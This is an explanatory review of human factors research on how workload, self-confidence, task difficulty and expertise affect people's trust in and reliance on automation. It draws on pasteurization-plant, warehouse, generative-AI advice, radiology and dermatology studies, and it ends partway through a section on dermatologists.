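# Workload, self-confidence and task conditions as influences on trust in automation

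## What a situational influence is, and how trust differs from reliance

Trust in automation is a person's attitude towards a machine or program that does part of a task the person could do, from a fire alarm to an AI adviser. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with technical systems, have examined it since the 1980s, largely because people often use automation badly. Some rely on it when they should not. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Others reject automation that would have helped them, as some paper mill operators did with automatic controllers. Lee and See (2004) recount both cases in their review, *Trust in automation*, and attribute such failures partly to trust that does not match what the machine can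 do.

How much a person trusts or uses automation depends a good deal on the machine, above all on its reliability, which is the share of cases in which it is right. A situational influence is a condition of the person or the surroundings that changes that trust or use while the machine and its reliability stay the same. Possible examples include confidence in one's own skill, tiredness, competing work, a deadline and an employer's rules.

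Suppose an operator at a waterworks monitors pumps using a fault alarm that is right nine times in ten. On a quiet Sunday, she checks the pressure readings after each alarm and stops the pump only if they agree. On Monday, a colleague is off sick and the phone keeps ringing, so she stops the pump as soon as the alarm sounds. The alarm is equally accurate on both days. Someone who saw only the log of shutdowns would probably conclude that she trusted it more on Monday. She might say that her opinion of the alarm hadn't changed and that she had no time to check the readings. The log is consistent with both explanations, but they call for different remedies. She needs to learn about the alarm's errors if her trust has risen too far, but she needs another operator to help her if she was just busy.

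### Attitude and behaviour

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Because the definition requires vulnerability, an operator who loses nothing when an alarm fails has no need to trust it.

Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. They draw on the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, who argue that beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. Other writers have defined trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, or even as the act of doing so. Lee and See reject both definitions for research on automation, because workload, self-confidence and lack of time can all affect whether trust leads to reliance. Anyone who counts the behaviour itself as trust will attribute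 the effects of these influences to trust.

Reliance is the behaviour of switching automation on, following its advice or leaving a task to it. Researchers measure reliance by watching what people do, and trust by asking them. Compliance is the part of reliance that involves acting on an alert or prompt. Reliance also includes taking the absence of an alert as a sign that all is well. Usage varies, however. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, calls the whole behaviour "dependence" and keeps "reliance" for the response to the absence of an alert. Monitoring means checking the automation by looking at it or at the raw data behind it, and experimenters often record it with eye tracking.

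Each of these can change while the others stay the same. Our waterworks operator might hear of a failure at another plant and trust her alarm less, but still obey it because the rules require her to, so only her trust changes. If the spare pump breaks down and a missed fault would do more harm, she may begin to act on doubtful alarms she used to dismiss. Her compliance can rise in this way without any change in her opinion of the alarm. When the alarm is silent, she may no longer stop pumps on a hunch because she is too busy, which raises her reliance but leaves her compliance unchanged. On an idle afternoon, she may check the readings far more often than usual but follow the alarm in just as many cases, so only her monitoring changes.

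Experiments also show that trust and behaviour can change separately. Patton reviewed studies that varied how much participants had to do. In one, by Zhang and Yang, a heavier task load left both trust and reliance unchanged, but people spent less time looking at the automated task. In another, by Karpinsky and colleagues, people also looked less as their workload rose, and their trust fell. Trust did not rise in either experiment, although less looking is usually taken as a sign of more trust, so eye movements are a doubtful measure of trust when people are busy. Reliance is not much better as a measure, since its average correlation with rated trust is small in the studies Patton collected.

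### Conditions inside and outside the operator

The most widely used inventory of situational conditions comes from *Trust in automation*, a review by Hoff and Bashir (2015). It covers 101 papers from January 2002 to June 2013, containing 127 eligible studies in which people worked with an automated system to achieve a goal.

Variation in trust can be sorted into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation regardless of context, and it varies with factors such as culture, age and personality. Situational trust varies with the operator's present state and surroundings. Learned trust comes from experience with the particular system and from what the person heard about it before first using it.

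Hoff and Bashir divide situational influences on trust into external and internal ones. The external influences are the type of system, its complexity, the difficulty of the task, workload, perceived risks, perceived benefits, the organizational setting and the framing of the task. The internal influences are self-confidence, expertise in the subject matter, mood and attentional capacity. The first two external influences describe the machine, so they do not vary when the machine is held constant. The other external influences affect the operator partly through perception. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025), for instance, based two measures on Hoff and Bashir's external influences. It asked people who had watched videos of a self-driving car to rate, from 0 to 10, how risky and how difficult each driving situation would be in the real world.

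Self-confidence, expertise, mood and attentional capacity are internal to the operator, but they count as situational influences because they change with the occasion or the task. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* describes them as "context-dependent human characteristics". The same person can be cheerful at nine and irritable by noon. Self-confidence here means the belief that one can do this task well without the automation, and it can be high for one task and low for the next. Attentional capacity shrinks when someone is tired or has other things to watch.

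Expertise is the hardest influence to class as situational, because it takes years to build and lasts. But it depends on the task, since an anaesthetist is an expert in the operating theatre and may be a beginner with tax software. It is also knowledge of the work, whereas knowledge of the machine would belong to learned trust. The two kinds of knowledge can affect trust in opposite ways. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022) notes that a good reputation may raise users' initial trust in a system, while users who are experts in the automated process may trust it less.

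The border between the lists is not sharp. Patton adopts a definition of workload as the ratio of the mental resources a task requires to those the person has available. The task's requirements are external and the person's resources are internal, so a sleepless night can raise workload even when the task has not changed. Authors also use different labels. Pak, Rovira and colleagues (2017), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust?*, use "internal factors" for age and culture, which Hoff and Bashir place in the dispositional layer.

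Two features of the review limit what we can conclude from its lists. First, its sample leans heavily towards certain kinds of automation. According to the breakdown that Pak and colleagues reproduce, 31 of the 127 studies concerned aids for telling friend from foe in combat, and 95 concerned automation that selects or recommends a decision. Only five concerned automation that carries out an action. Second, and more important for the difference between attitude and behaviour, the review required each study to relate some variable either to trust or to "a trust-related behavior". A condition can therefore appear on the lists because it changed what people did, whether or not anyone asked them about their trust.

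The same ambiguity carries over into the definition of situational trust. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024), a validation study of trust questionnaires, quotes a definition that covers how context affects both the development of trust and "how trust influences behavioral outcomes". These are separate processes, and only the first requires a change in trust. *Neural Correlates of Trust in Automation* goes further and describes situational trust as "trusting behavior", which leaves no word for the attitude.

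### Four routes from situation to behaviour

Even when the machine stays the same, the situation could change a person's behaviour in at least four ways. Most of the factors involved are in Lee and See's model of reliance, in which trust combines with workload, perceived risk, self-confidence and the effort of engaging the automation to form an intention to rely on it. Time limits and configuration errors then affect whether the person acts on that intention.

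A situation can change how an operator behaves by changing her trust in the automation, which is the route most people assume. An anxious operator, for example, might come to see an alarm as less dependable than she did when calm, even though it has worked no differently, and so begin to overrule it.

In the comparison route, a person's trust in the machine stays the same, but her view of the alternative, such as her own judgement, changes. If a bad week has shaken her faith in her own reading of the gauges, she may hand over more decisions to an alarm that she trusts exactly as much as before. Self-confidence is the main candidate for what changes. Lee and See report an analysis by Lee and Moray that found trust in a controller to be independent of self-confidence, so a change in either one can widen or narrow the gap between them.

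Task conditions can change reliance without changing operators' trust in the machine or their confidence in themselves. Working by hand and checking the machine's output both take effort. When operators have many other duties, both become harder, and accepting the output becomes relatively easier. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* describes an extreme case in which operators under very high workload are likely to rely on an automated assistant even if they do not trust it. *Research on factors affecting trust formation of generative AI agents* similarly argues that complex tasks may make an AI system's results seem more burdensome to verify, though it offers this as grounds for a hypothesis and not as a finding.

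The effort and time needed to set up and engage a system can also keep people from using automation. Lee and See point out that an operator may trust an aid and intend to use it but not have time to switch it on. A busy spell can therefore increase reliance on an aid that is always running and reduce the use of one that needs configuring first. Checking automation less often is not necessarily a mistake. Lee and See cite Moray's suggestion that operators who look only occasionally may be striking a sensible balance between the effort of monitoring and the chance of a failure.

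In the exposure route, the situation changes how much of the automation's behaviour a person sees, and so what she comes to believe about it. People can watch an always-on aid, such as a display that highlights possible targets, even while they ignore its suggestions. With optional automation, such as a controller that runs a pump once someone engages it, they can see how it performs only by using it. An operator whom circumstances lead to work by hand therefore gets no evidence that might change her mind. Lee and See offer this as one reason why trust in such controllers does not fully recover after their reliability improves. Heavy reliance can also hide evidence. An operator who has stopped checking the pressure readings will miss many of the alarm's errors, and her trust may keep growing despite them.

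According to Patton, Hoff and Bashir also argue that some factors can alter reliance without altering trust: the effort of engaging a system, the alternatives to it, time constraints, and the operator's awareness of the situation and physical well-being. They add that trust and reliance are less closely related when people cannot judge how much the automation is helping or have little freedom to decide.

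### Data that would separate the routes

Experimenters cannot tell the four routes apart from behaviour alone, because all four can end in the same act. They also need ratings of trust and self-confidence taken within each condition, some record of what people looked at, and ideally a further manipulation aimed at only one route.

| Route | Rated trust | What else to look for | A manipulation that would test it |
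|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Changes once the condition begins, before the machine has produced anything new | Reliance shifts most in the people whose trust shifts most | Put people in the condition and ask for ratings before they see any output |
| Comparison | Steady | Rated self-confidence changes, and reliance changes with it | Alter self-confidence alone, for example through feedback on manual performance |
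| Cost | Steady, as is self-confidence | Reliance and monitoring change with the effort or time that each option takes | Make checking nearly free, for example by keeping the raw data in view |
| Exposure | Changes gradually, in step with what the person has seen | The change outlasts the condition | Show everyone the same record of the machine's successes and errors |

Most of the practical difficulty comes from when trust is measured. Many experiments measure it only once, at the end, when any immediate effect of the condition has mixed with the effects of what participants learned during the task. In Patton's experiment with four levels of task difficulty, participants rated trust and self-confidence only after the whole task, so Patton could not tell whether either had changed from one level to the next. But pausing the task to ask more often gives busy participants a rest, which weakens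 the condition being studied.

Trust also has inertia, meaning that earlier events continue to affect it. Lee and See describe a time-series analysis by Lee and Moray in which a fault affected trust most strongly at first and less over time. The equation accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variance in operators' reliance. A rating taken just after a switch from a quiet period to a busy one may therefore still reflect the quiet period.

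Ratings also have weaknesses. Kohn et al. (2021) complain that researchers, especially novices, tend to use home-made trust questionnaires that nobody has validated, and that they may misunderstand what their measures capture. A steady score on a poor questionnaire is weak evidence that trust did not change, though it is better than no score. Studies that infer trust from compliance cannot detect the comparison or cost routes, because they record every change in behaviour as a change in trust. Studies that collect only ratings can reveal differences in attitude but do not measure behaviour. Pak and colleagues, for example, asked 146 people how far they trusted the devices in short written scenarios.

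One route can also lead to another. On her busy Monday the waterworks operator stops checking the alarm because checking takes time she needs for other work. She then sees few of its mistakes, and after some weeks of short staffing she may come to think more highly of it. Lee and See describe how a small initial difference can grow in this way when one person uses the automation and comes to trust it, while another works by hand and trusts it less. If the operator's trust and reliance were measured only at the end of those weeks, both would be high, and the trust would seem to have come first. Ratings from the early days of the shortage would be needed to show that her behaviour changed before her opinion did.

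## Self-confidence weighed against trust in the machine

In the comparison route, people judge the machine against themselves. Researchers have tested this idea since the early 1990s and usually measure self-confidence with a single question. For example, Patton asked people how confident they were that they could complete a task without the aid.

Self-confidence is a belief about one's own skill, and it can be wrong. An operator who spots six faults in ten by eye may be sure she spots nearly all of them, while a colleague who spots nine in ten may doubt every reading. Each has only her own belief to go by when deciding whether to hand the job to a machine.

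Self-confidence is similar to what the psychologist Albert Bandura calls self-efficacy, the belief that one can organize and carry out the actions needed for a particular result. Psychologists generally regard self-efficacy as more specific to its context, and they have done more to validate the questions that measure it. The distinction may matter little here, since ratings of the two correlated at 0.89 in Patton's ship-detection experiment. Participants seem to have treated the two questions as nearly the same.

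### A rule and a curve

In the simplest version of the comparison idea, a person uses the automation if the trust–self-confidence gap, T − S, is above zero and works by hand if it is below zero. T is the person's rated trust in the automation and S is their rated self-confidence, both on the same scale.

Under this rule, two people who trust a machine equally may make opposite choices. But as a description of behaviour it is too rigid, because a tiny change in either rating around zero would turn someone who never uses the machine into someone who always does. A smooth curve is more plausible:

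P(use) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b(T − S)))

The parameter b sets how steeply the chance of use rises with the gap, and a is the person's leaning for or against automation when trust and self-confidence are equal. If a is zero, the chance of use at that point is 50%. As b grows, the curve approaches the rigid rule.

Suppose our waterworks operator can set a pump herself or switch on a controller to do it. Her trust in the controller stays at 6 out of 10, but a run of bad weeks lowers her self-confidence. The figures below are invented, with b set at 0.8.

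| Trust | Self-confidence | Gap | Chance of use, no leaning (a = 0) | Chance of use, leaning towards automation (a = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | −2 | 17% | 35% |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 50% | 73% |
| 6 | 4 | +2 | 83% | 93% |

Her chance of using the controller rises from 17% to 83% with no change in her trust. The last column is for a colleague who gives the same ratings but likes automation in general. He uses the controller about a third of the time even when his self-confidence exceeds his trust in it.

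### The pasteurization plant

Most later work builds on experiments by John Lee and Neville Moray. Their participants ran a simulated pasteurization plant, which heats a liquid to kill germs, and could leave each of its three automatic controllers running or take over by hand. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) describes four experiments with this plant.

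The experimenters introduced faults that made the plant depart from the settings the operators had chosen. Raeth and Reising (1998) describe these faults in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, which reuses Lee and Moray's equations in a model of fighter pilots for the US Air Force. A faulty setting was off by a constant amount plus random variation, and the average error was 15%, 20%, 30% or 35%. The operators were inexperienced, and they rated their trust as they went along. Lee and Moray's trust scale, which Patton later reused, has four questions: how predictable the system is, how far the operator can count on it, how much faith the operator has that it will cope in future, and how much the operator trusts it overall.

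From the ratings Lee and Moray derived an equation for trust on a scale of 1 to 10:

trust now = 0.570 × previous trust − 0.740 × present fault + 0.296 × previous fault + 0.062 × present performance − 0.013 × previous performance

In the equation, faults are coded from 1 to 4 in order of size, and performance is a percentage of the best the plant could do. If a 30% fault, coded 3, lasts for one period and production holds up, trust drops by 2.2 points at once and is still down 0.4 points in the next period and 0.2 points in the one after. If the fault persists, the loss grows from 2.2 points to 2.6 and then 2.8, and levels off at about 3.1. Trust in this equation depends on how the machine behaves and how well the plant runs, and self-confidence is not included.

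Self-confidence comes in when the operator decides who should do the work. Lee and Moray's second equation, from 1994, predicts the share of control that an operator gives to the automation:

automatic share now = φ × previous automatic share + A₁ × (T − S) + A₂ × individual bias + A₃ × random variation

The first term is habit. Someone who has been running a pump automatically tends to continue, and the weight φ determines how strongly. Habit also spreads the effect of the gap over later periods. If φ were 0.5 (an invented value), a lasting change in the gap that at first raised automatic control by 10 percentage points would raise it by 15 in the next period and eventually by 20. Individual bias is a person's steady preference for automatic or manual control, regardless of the current ratings. Lee found in the third experiment that these biases matched the operators' general attitudes towards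 automation, so they belong to the dispositional rather than the situational layer of trust.

This equation accounted for the 60% to 86% of variance mentioned earlier, and the third experiment confirmed it under different faults. Steady personal preferences and the operator's own recent behaviour account for some of that variance, so the figure does not measure how much the gap between trust and self-confidence contributes. The falls in trust caused by the faults are not situational effects either, because the faults are changes in the machine. Operators' use of the controllers followed trust and self-confidence together, which is the finding relevant to the comparison route. In the fourth experiment, operators also looked more often at controllers they did not trust.

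Simulations by Raeth and Reising show how much the use of automation depends on the weights. They gave an imaginary experienced pilot a weight of 0.80 on the gap between trust and self-confidence and 0.10 on individual bias, and an inexperienced one 0.33 and 0.57. When a decision aid failed twice during a simulated ground attack, the experienced pilot left 29% and then 14% of the work to the automation, and the inexperienced one left 41% and then 34%. No pilots took part, so these figures follow from the model's assumptions. Raeth and Reising also set self-confidence at 100 minus the percentage of danger instead of measuring it. But an interview with a Hollywood stunt performer, who felt normal only in the middle of a stunt, made them wonder whether danger gives some people more confidence.

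### Beliefs about skill and actual skill

In Victor Riley's experiments in the mid-1990s, as Patton recounts them, people who felt more self-confident used the automation less. But their self-confidence was a poor guide to how well they did the task, and their accuracy by hand did not correlate with how much they used the automation. There was no sign that the least skilled people used it most, as they would have if people chose sensibly between themselves and the machine. Riley varied many things at once, so it is hard to isolate the effect of any one of them.

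De Vries, Midden and Bouwhuis reached a similar result in 2003 with a route-planning task and an optional aid. Participants used the aid more when their trust in it was high compared with their self-confidence. Those who had planned routes badly by hand were no more likely to choose it than those who had planned well. Participants chose the aid more often when it was more reliable, which fits the idea that they weighed trust against self-confidence if its reliability raised their trust.

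Work by Moray and colleagues from 2000 supports that last step. According to Patton, the reliability of the automation affected operators' trust but not their self-confidence. The two ratings therefore measure more than a general feeling that things are going well. An experimenter can change trust by changing the automation's reliability, but needs another way to change self-confidence. The order of practice may be one, since Moray and colleagues found that operators were more self-confident if they had done the task by hand before using the automation.

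Riley also suggested to Raeth and Reising that pilots who can do a task by hand will switch the automation off quickly when it fails and back on slowly when it recovers, and they report that his data support this. The simple curve does not predict this difference, because the same pair of ratings gives the same chance of use whether the automation is failing or recovering. Explaining it requires an additional factor, such as trust that returns slowly or the habit term in Lee and Moray's equation.

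### The warehouse experiment

These early studies were small or changed several things at once. Patton tested the comparison idea with more people and changed fewer things at once. The participants were 155 undergraduates, and the main comparisons include 143 of them.

Each student did two jobs side by side on one screen. On one half, a truck filled with packages over 19 to 29 seconds, and the student then had three seconds to click a button to dispatch it. On the other half, a four-letter package code appeared, and the student had four seconds to find its match among four options. The aid helped only with the trucks. It displayed "DISPATCH" in large red letters when a truck was supposedly full, but the student still had to click. It was right in 13 of 15 cases. It missed one full truck and gave one false alarm for a truck that was at least three-quarters full.

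Patton varied the difficulty of the package job by changing the letters. In the easy version the wrong options looked nothing like the right one, and in the hard version they shared letters or shapes with it, as OQPC and OQCU do. At each level of difficulty, every student worked one block with the aid and one without, then chose whether to have it on or off for a third block and could not switch during it. After each third block, the students rated their trust in the aid and their self-confidence in doing the truck job by hand, on scales from 1 to 10. Patton waited until then to ask for the ratings so that the questions would not influence the choice.

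The harder codes had the intended effect on performance. Correct matches fell from 93% to 81%, and correctly dispatched trucks fell from 63% to 57%, although the truck job itself was the same. Rated workload rose slightly, from 3.33 to 3.55 on a five-point scale. But the choice of aid hardly changed: 60% switched it on in the hard condition and 55% in the easy one, a difference that chance could easily produce. Trust was 5.35 and 5.49. Self-confidence averaged 6.55 in one condition and 6.33 in the other, again with no reliable difference. (Patton lists the higher figure under the easy condition in the text and under the hard one in a summary table.)

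This null result gives some support to the idea that people choose by weighing trust against self-confidence. If the extra difficulty changes neither, their choices should not change, and they didn't. The students got worse at dispatching trucks but felt no less able to do it. Another explanation is that they saw no reason to want help with trucks when only the packages had become harder.

Patton then divided the students into those who never switched the aid on, those who did so once and those who did so both times. Trust was lower among the students who never used the aid than in the other two groups, which did not differ from each other. Self-confidence was highest among students who never used the aid, lower among those who used it once and lowest among those who used it both times. The gap between self-confidence and trust separated the three groups best. Patton's test statistic, which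 is larger when the groups differ more, was 19.3 for the gap, 13.9 for self-confidence and 8.0 for trust. Patton did not test whether the difference between the results for the gap and for self-confidence alone was larger than chance would produce.

The students' average ratings do not fit the rigid rule. Their self-confidence exceeded their trust by about one point, a gap of roughly −1, yet they chose the aid more than half the time. A few very self-confident students might have pulled the average down, but it seems more likely that the tipping point is not zero. The two scores may not be directly comparable, because the trust score combines four questions, including one about faith that the system will cope with anything in future, while the self-confidence score comes from a single question about a simple job.

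The order of practice also affected the choice. Students who had first worked by hand chose the aid 65% of the time, compared with 51% for those who had started with it. Patton had expected the opposite, reasoning that people would stay with the method they used first. The average gap between trust and self-confidence was practically identical in the two groups (−1.00 and −1.03), so it cannot explain the difference. Patton suggests that students who had struggled by hand noticed more clearly how the aid helped them.

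The experiment's main weakness is that students gave their ratings after a block in which they had chosen whether to use the aid. Using it gave them more recent experience of its alerts, while working without it gave them more practice by hand. Their choices could therefore have produced the differences in trust and self-confidence, or at least widened them.

### Problems with the gap as a measure

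Subtracting one rating from another has a statistical cost. Every rating contains some noise, from a passing mood or a careless click, and when the errors are unrelated, the variance of the noise in a difference is the sum of the variances in its two parts. How much this matters depends on how closely the ratings go together. If both have the same spread, then

consistency of the gap = (average consistency of the two ratings − their correlation) / (1 − their correlation)

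where consistency is the share of the variation in a score that is not noise. Take two ratings with a consistency of 0.8 each (an invented figure). If they are unrelated, the gap is as consistent as they are. If they correlate at 0.3, its consistency falls to about 0.71, and at 0.6 it is only 0.5. The loss is therefore modest if trust and self-confidence are nearly independent, as Lee and Moray reported, and serious if they are not.

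Researchers can ask people directly to compare themselves with the automation, rather than subtracting one rating from another. In a ship-detection experiment, Patton asked participants how far they agreed that the automation was better at the task than they were, and that they were better than the automation. The combined answers correlated with use of the automation at 0.24, while the difference between trust and self-confidence ratings correlated at 0.32. The difference was the better predictor, but it accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in use.

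Subtraction also gives a point of trust the same weight as a point of self-confidence. Raeth and Reising acknowledge that the two may not count equally and suggest separate weights. In the curve, that would mean replacing b(T − S) with b₁T − b₂S and estimating both weights from the data. The evidence on which weight is larger is mixed. In the ship-detection experiment just mentioned, self-confidence predicted use better than trust did. In a 2019 study of decision aids, Wiczorek and Meyer found that trust affected reliance but self-confidence did not.

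Patton suggests that the kind of automation explains the conflict, because Wiczorek and Meyer studied an always-on aid and the ship-detection participants could switch theirs on or off. This is plausible, since people deciding whether to turn on an aid have to consider whether they need it, while people who already have its advice may consider only whether to believe it. But the two studies also differed in their tasks and measures, so an experiment would have to test both kinds of aid on the same task to settle the matter.

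Wiczorek and Meyer also found that people whose self-confidence exceeded their trust did not do everything by hand, which counts against the rigid rule. Patton attributes the finding to individual differences and thinks the comparison idea survives as an imperfect predictor. The curve can fit such people, like the waterworks colleague who leans towards automation, but a curve with a separate leaning for each person can fit almost any single choice. A better test would be to follow the same people over time and check whether their use of automation changes when their self-confidence does. Lee and Moray's time series come closest to this.

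People misjudge their own skill, but this does not count against the comparison idea as an account of behaviour, because the idea concerns what they believe. It does mean that they can follow the rule and still choose badly. Suppose an operator gets 70% of cases right but believes she gets 90%, and she correctly believes that an aid gets 85%. She will work by hand and lose 15 percentage points of accuracy. She needs feedback on her own results, since her opinion of the aid is already accurate.

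### Confidence and advice from generative AI

People using a chatbot or similar system must decide whether to ask for its help and how much of the answer to use. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, measured both decisions. In their first study, 200 people, chosen to match the US population in age and gender, planned a staff retreat, a recruitment event, a camping trip and a dinner party. Before planning each event, they rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI from 1 to 7. They could then press a button to see advice that GPT-4 had written beforehand. Everyone who asked saw the same text for a given event, apart from its layout, so differences in prompt-writing skill did not affect the advice.

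Participants asked for the advice on 81% of occasions. A rise of one standard deviation in confidence in the AI multiplied the odds of a request by about five, and an equivalent rise in self-confidence divided them by slightly more than five. The two effects did not depend on each other. These results are very close to what the curve implies, which is two weights of similar size and opposite sign. Because people gave these ratings before they chose, the choice on that occasion could not have produced the ratings, whereas in the warehouse it could have. Asking first carries the risk that Patton wanted to avoid, which is that questions about confidence prompt people to make a comparison they would not otherwise have made.

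Confidence was much less related to how closely people followed the advice once they had it. Colombatto and colleagues measured reliance as the similarity between the advice and the submitted plan, from 0 to 1. Similarity fell with self-confidence and rose with confidence in the AI, but by only 0.02 or 0.03 per standard deviation. Most people who asked for advice followed it closely, with similarity above 0.8 in 53% of the plans written with advice, compared with 5% of those written without it.

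Participants in this study reported their own confidence and how often they use AI elsewhere, whereas the requests for advice and the similarity scores are records of behaviour. The distinction matters even within the study, because people who reported frequent AI use relied on the advice slightly more than others once they had it but were no more likely to ask for it.

The researchers had also removed one important step from each piece of advice. That step appeared in 30% of the plans people wrote without advice but only 15% of those written with it, so many people who took advice probably did not check for missing steps. Plans written with advice were still more complete overall. GPT-4 scored them as covering 55% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 27% for plans written without advice. Among people who took advice, those with more self-confidence wrote slightly less complete plans.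 Colombatto and colleagues argue that people who declined advice had better insight into their own performance, but the evidence is weak because the relation between self-confidence and completeness in that group was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Taking advice also changed people's confidence. In the first study, confidence in the AI rose more among people who had asked for its help, and self-confidence rose more among those who had declined it, so each choice tended to strengthen the belief that had favoured it. Because people had chosen for themselves, the two groups may have differed in other ways. In a second study, the researchers therefore randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice or not. Receiving advice raised people's confidence in both the AI and themselves. Relying on a system may therefore increase both kinds of confidence, and the gap between them could widen,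 narrow or stay the same.

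## Expertise in the task

Experienced people are often confident as well, so the effects of self-confidence are easily mistaken for those of expertise. Suppose an engineer who has run pumps for twenty years moves to a waterworks with a fault alarm she has never used. She has expertise in the task because she knows a great deal about pumps, although she knows nothing about the alarm and may doubt herself on her first day. A trainee who has sat beside the same alarm for six months knows how often it sounds for no reason, but could not recognize a failing bearing and so lacks expertise in the task.

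Hoff and Bashir count expertise as situational because it varies with the task. The ideal experiment would therefore test the same people on a task they know and one they don't. Researchers usually compare experts with novices instead, and the two groups differ in age, training and experience with machines as well as in knowledge of the task.

### Why novices might defer

According to one argument, novices rely too much on automation because they have little knowledge to compare its advice with, are aware of this, and so defer to it, accepting errors that an expert would catch. The argument doesn't depend on novices trusting the machine more than experts do, because low self-confidence alone can leave their trust in the machine higher than their confidence in themselves.

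The fullest version is the theory of technology dominance, which the accounting researchers Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton published in 1998. They wanted to explain why large professional firms had almost entirely abandoned the expert systems they had promoted a decade earlier. Sutton, Arnold and Holt (2022), in *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance*, restate the original propositions and add to them. They define reliance as the degree to which people take a system's processes and outputs into account when making their own decisions. Reliance depends on the user's experience with the task, the task's complexity, the user's familiarity with the system, and how closely the system's way of working matches an expert's. Among people with little or moderate experience, reliance falls as experience grows. Experienced people rely on a system more when the task is complex. On complex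 tasks, they rely on it more when they know the system and it works much as they would.

Arnold and Sutton expect harm when the user's expertise doesn't match the system's. A novice who uses an expert-level system may make mistakes in gathering and interpreting the information it needs, and then cannot tell whether its answer is reasonable. When user and system are equally expert, more reliance should lead to better decisions. They also argue that years of continued use erode people's skills and slow the growth of knowledge in the whole profession.

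The theory mainly concerns behaviour, since trust is not one of its four conditions. According to Sutton and colleagues, only one experiment, by Hampton in 2005, has tested all four together. It supported all but familiarity, which Hampton could not assess because every participant rated it high. Williams found similar support in records of more than 100,000 credit-risk assessments, but used the decision aid's complexity as a stand-in for the task's.

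### Knowledge to check advice against

Experts tend to find relevant knowledge faster and filter out irrelevant information better, as *Doctors vs. Algorithms* notes, though they also share biases such as overconfidence with everyone else. Their knowledge should matter most when advice is wrong. Dratsch and colleagues tested this with 27 radiologists, who read 50 mammograms along with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly:

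| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The groups did almost equally well when the AI's suggestion was correct, so experience made a large difference only when the suggestion was wrong. Even the most experienced readers scored 37 percentage points lower with wrong suggestions than with correct ones. Deference to the AI may not fully explain the difference between the groups, because inexperienced readers would probably have misread more of those 12 mammograms without any suggestion. Accuracy scores also don't show whether the inexperienced readers trusted the AI more.

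Expertise should matter less when anyone can check the advice. Even a novice driver can check a forward-collision warning by looking at the car ahead. *Comparison of Experienced and Novice Drivers' Visual and Driving Behaviors* reports that, in a simulator, such a warning cut near-collisions by 64.5% and helped novice and experienced drivers to a similar extent. The experiment was small, however, and could have missed a modest difference between the groups.

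### Novices' opinion of their own knowledge

The evidence on whether novices know how little they know is mixed. Sutton and colleagues cite interviews by Stensjö in which junior auditors admitted that they did not really know what they were doing when they completed automated tasks. But they also cite Dowling and Leech, who studied a system that led auditors through their work step by step. Junior auditors who used it thought they were better at the job than their predecessors because they found the tasks so easy.

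Sutton and colleagues therefore add a proposition that novices misjudge their own knowledge more when they use intelligent systems. This doesn't fit easily with the simple argument, because someone who overrates her own judgement should defer less if she compares herself with the machine. But she may follow the machine without making that comparison. Sutton and colleagues suggest that she follows it because she spends her effort on completing the system's steps and has little left for the decision itself.

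### Farmers and doctors

Sanchez (2006), in *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid*, compared 20 young farmers with young adults who had no experience driving farm vehicles. In a simulated combine harvester, they used arrow keys to keep a drifting square inside a box while an automated system warned them of deer. Holding down the space bar let them look outside but disabled the arrow keys. The system was right in 95.4% of 240 fifteen-second periods. Nearly all its errors were false alarms for half of the participants and missed deer for the other half.

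Farmers looked outside more often than non-farmers during alarms, and farming experience accounted for about a quarter of the variation in checking. Yet the two groups did not differ reliably in how they rated their trust or the system's reliability. In the condition with missed deer, 50 of the 51 alarms were genuine. During the last half hour, most non-farmers began to act on these alarms without looking, but at least 70% of farmers kept checking from start to finish. Sanchez counts each look as a failure to rely on the system, although looking is also a way of monitoring it.

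Knowledge of farming is unlikely to have helped participants recognize a deer. Sanchez suggests that farmers were more aware of the consequences of a collision at harvest time. They may also have been used to machinery that rarely errs unless it has broken down, and so taken any error as a sign of lasting damage. That would be an effect of experience with other automation rather than expertise in the task. The farmers were also older than the non-farmers and scored lower on tests of vocabulary, spatial reasoning and mental speed, so the comparison does not isolate expertise.

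Riley had found the opposite with pilots, who relied on faulty automation more than students did. But the task in that study was to tell letters from numbers, so the pilots had no relevant expertise either. Their greater experience with automation is a more likely explanation.

Dermatologists provide a better test because their knowledge bears directly on the advice. In *Do physicians value decision support*, Dreiseitl and Binder (2005) asked 52 dermatologists to diagnose skin lesions from 25 images and decide whether to remove each lesion. The dermatologists then saw a computer's opinion and could change their minds. When the computer disagreed with them, they changed their diagnosis 24% of the time. More experienced dermatologists were slightly less likely to change, as were those who felt confident in their first diagnosis. Dreiseitl and Binder recorded reliance but did not report trust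 ratings.

Küper, Lodde and colleagues measured both in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*. In 2023 they recruited 223 dermatologists with an average of 15 years' experience. Each rated 24 lesions on a scale from benign to malignant, saw a rating from a simulated AI, and could then revise their own. The dermatologists knew the AI was about 80% accurate, but not which five of its ratings were wrong. The researchers measured reliance by the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from a first estimate towards the advice, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way).

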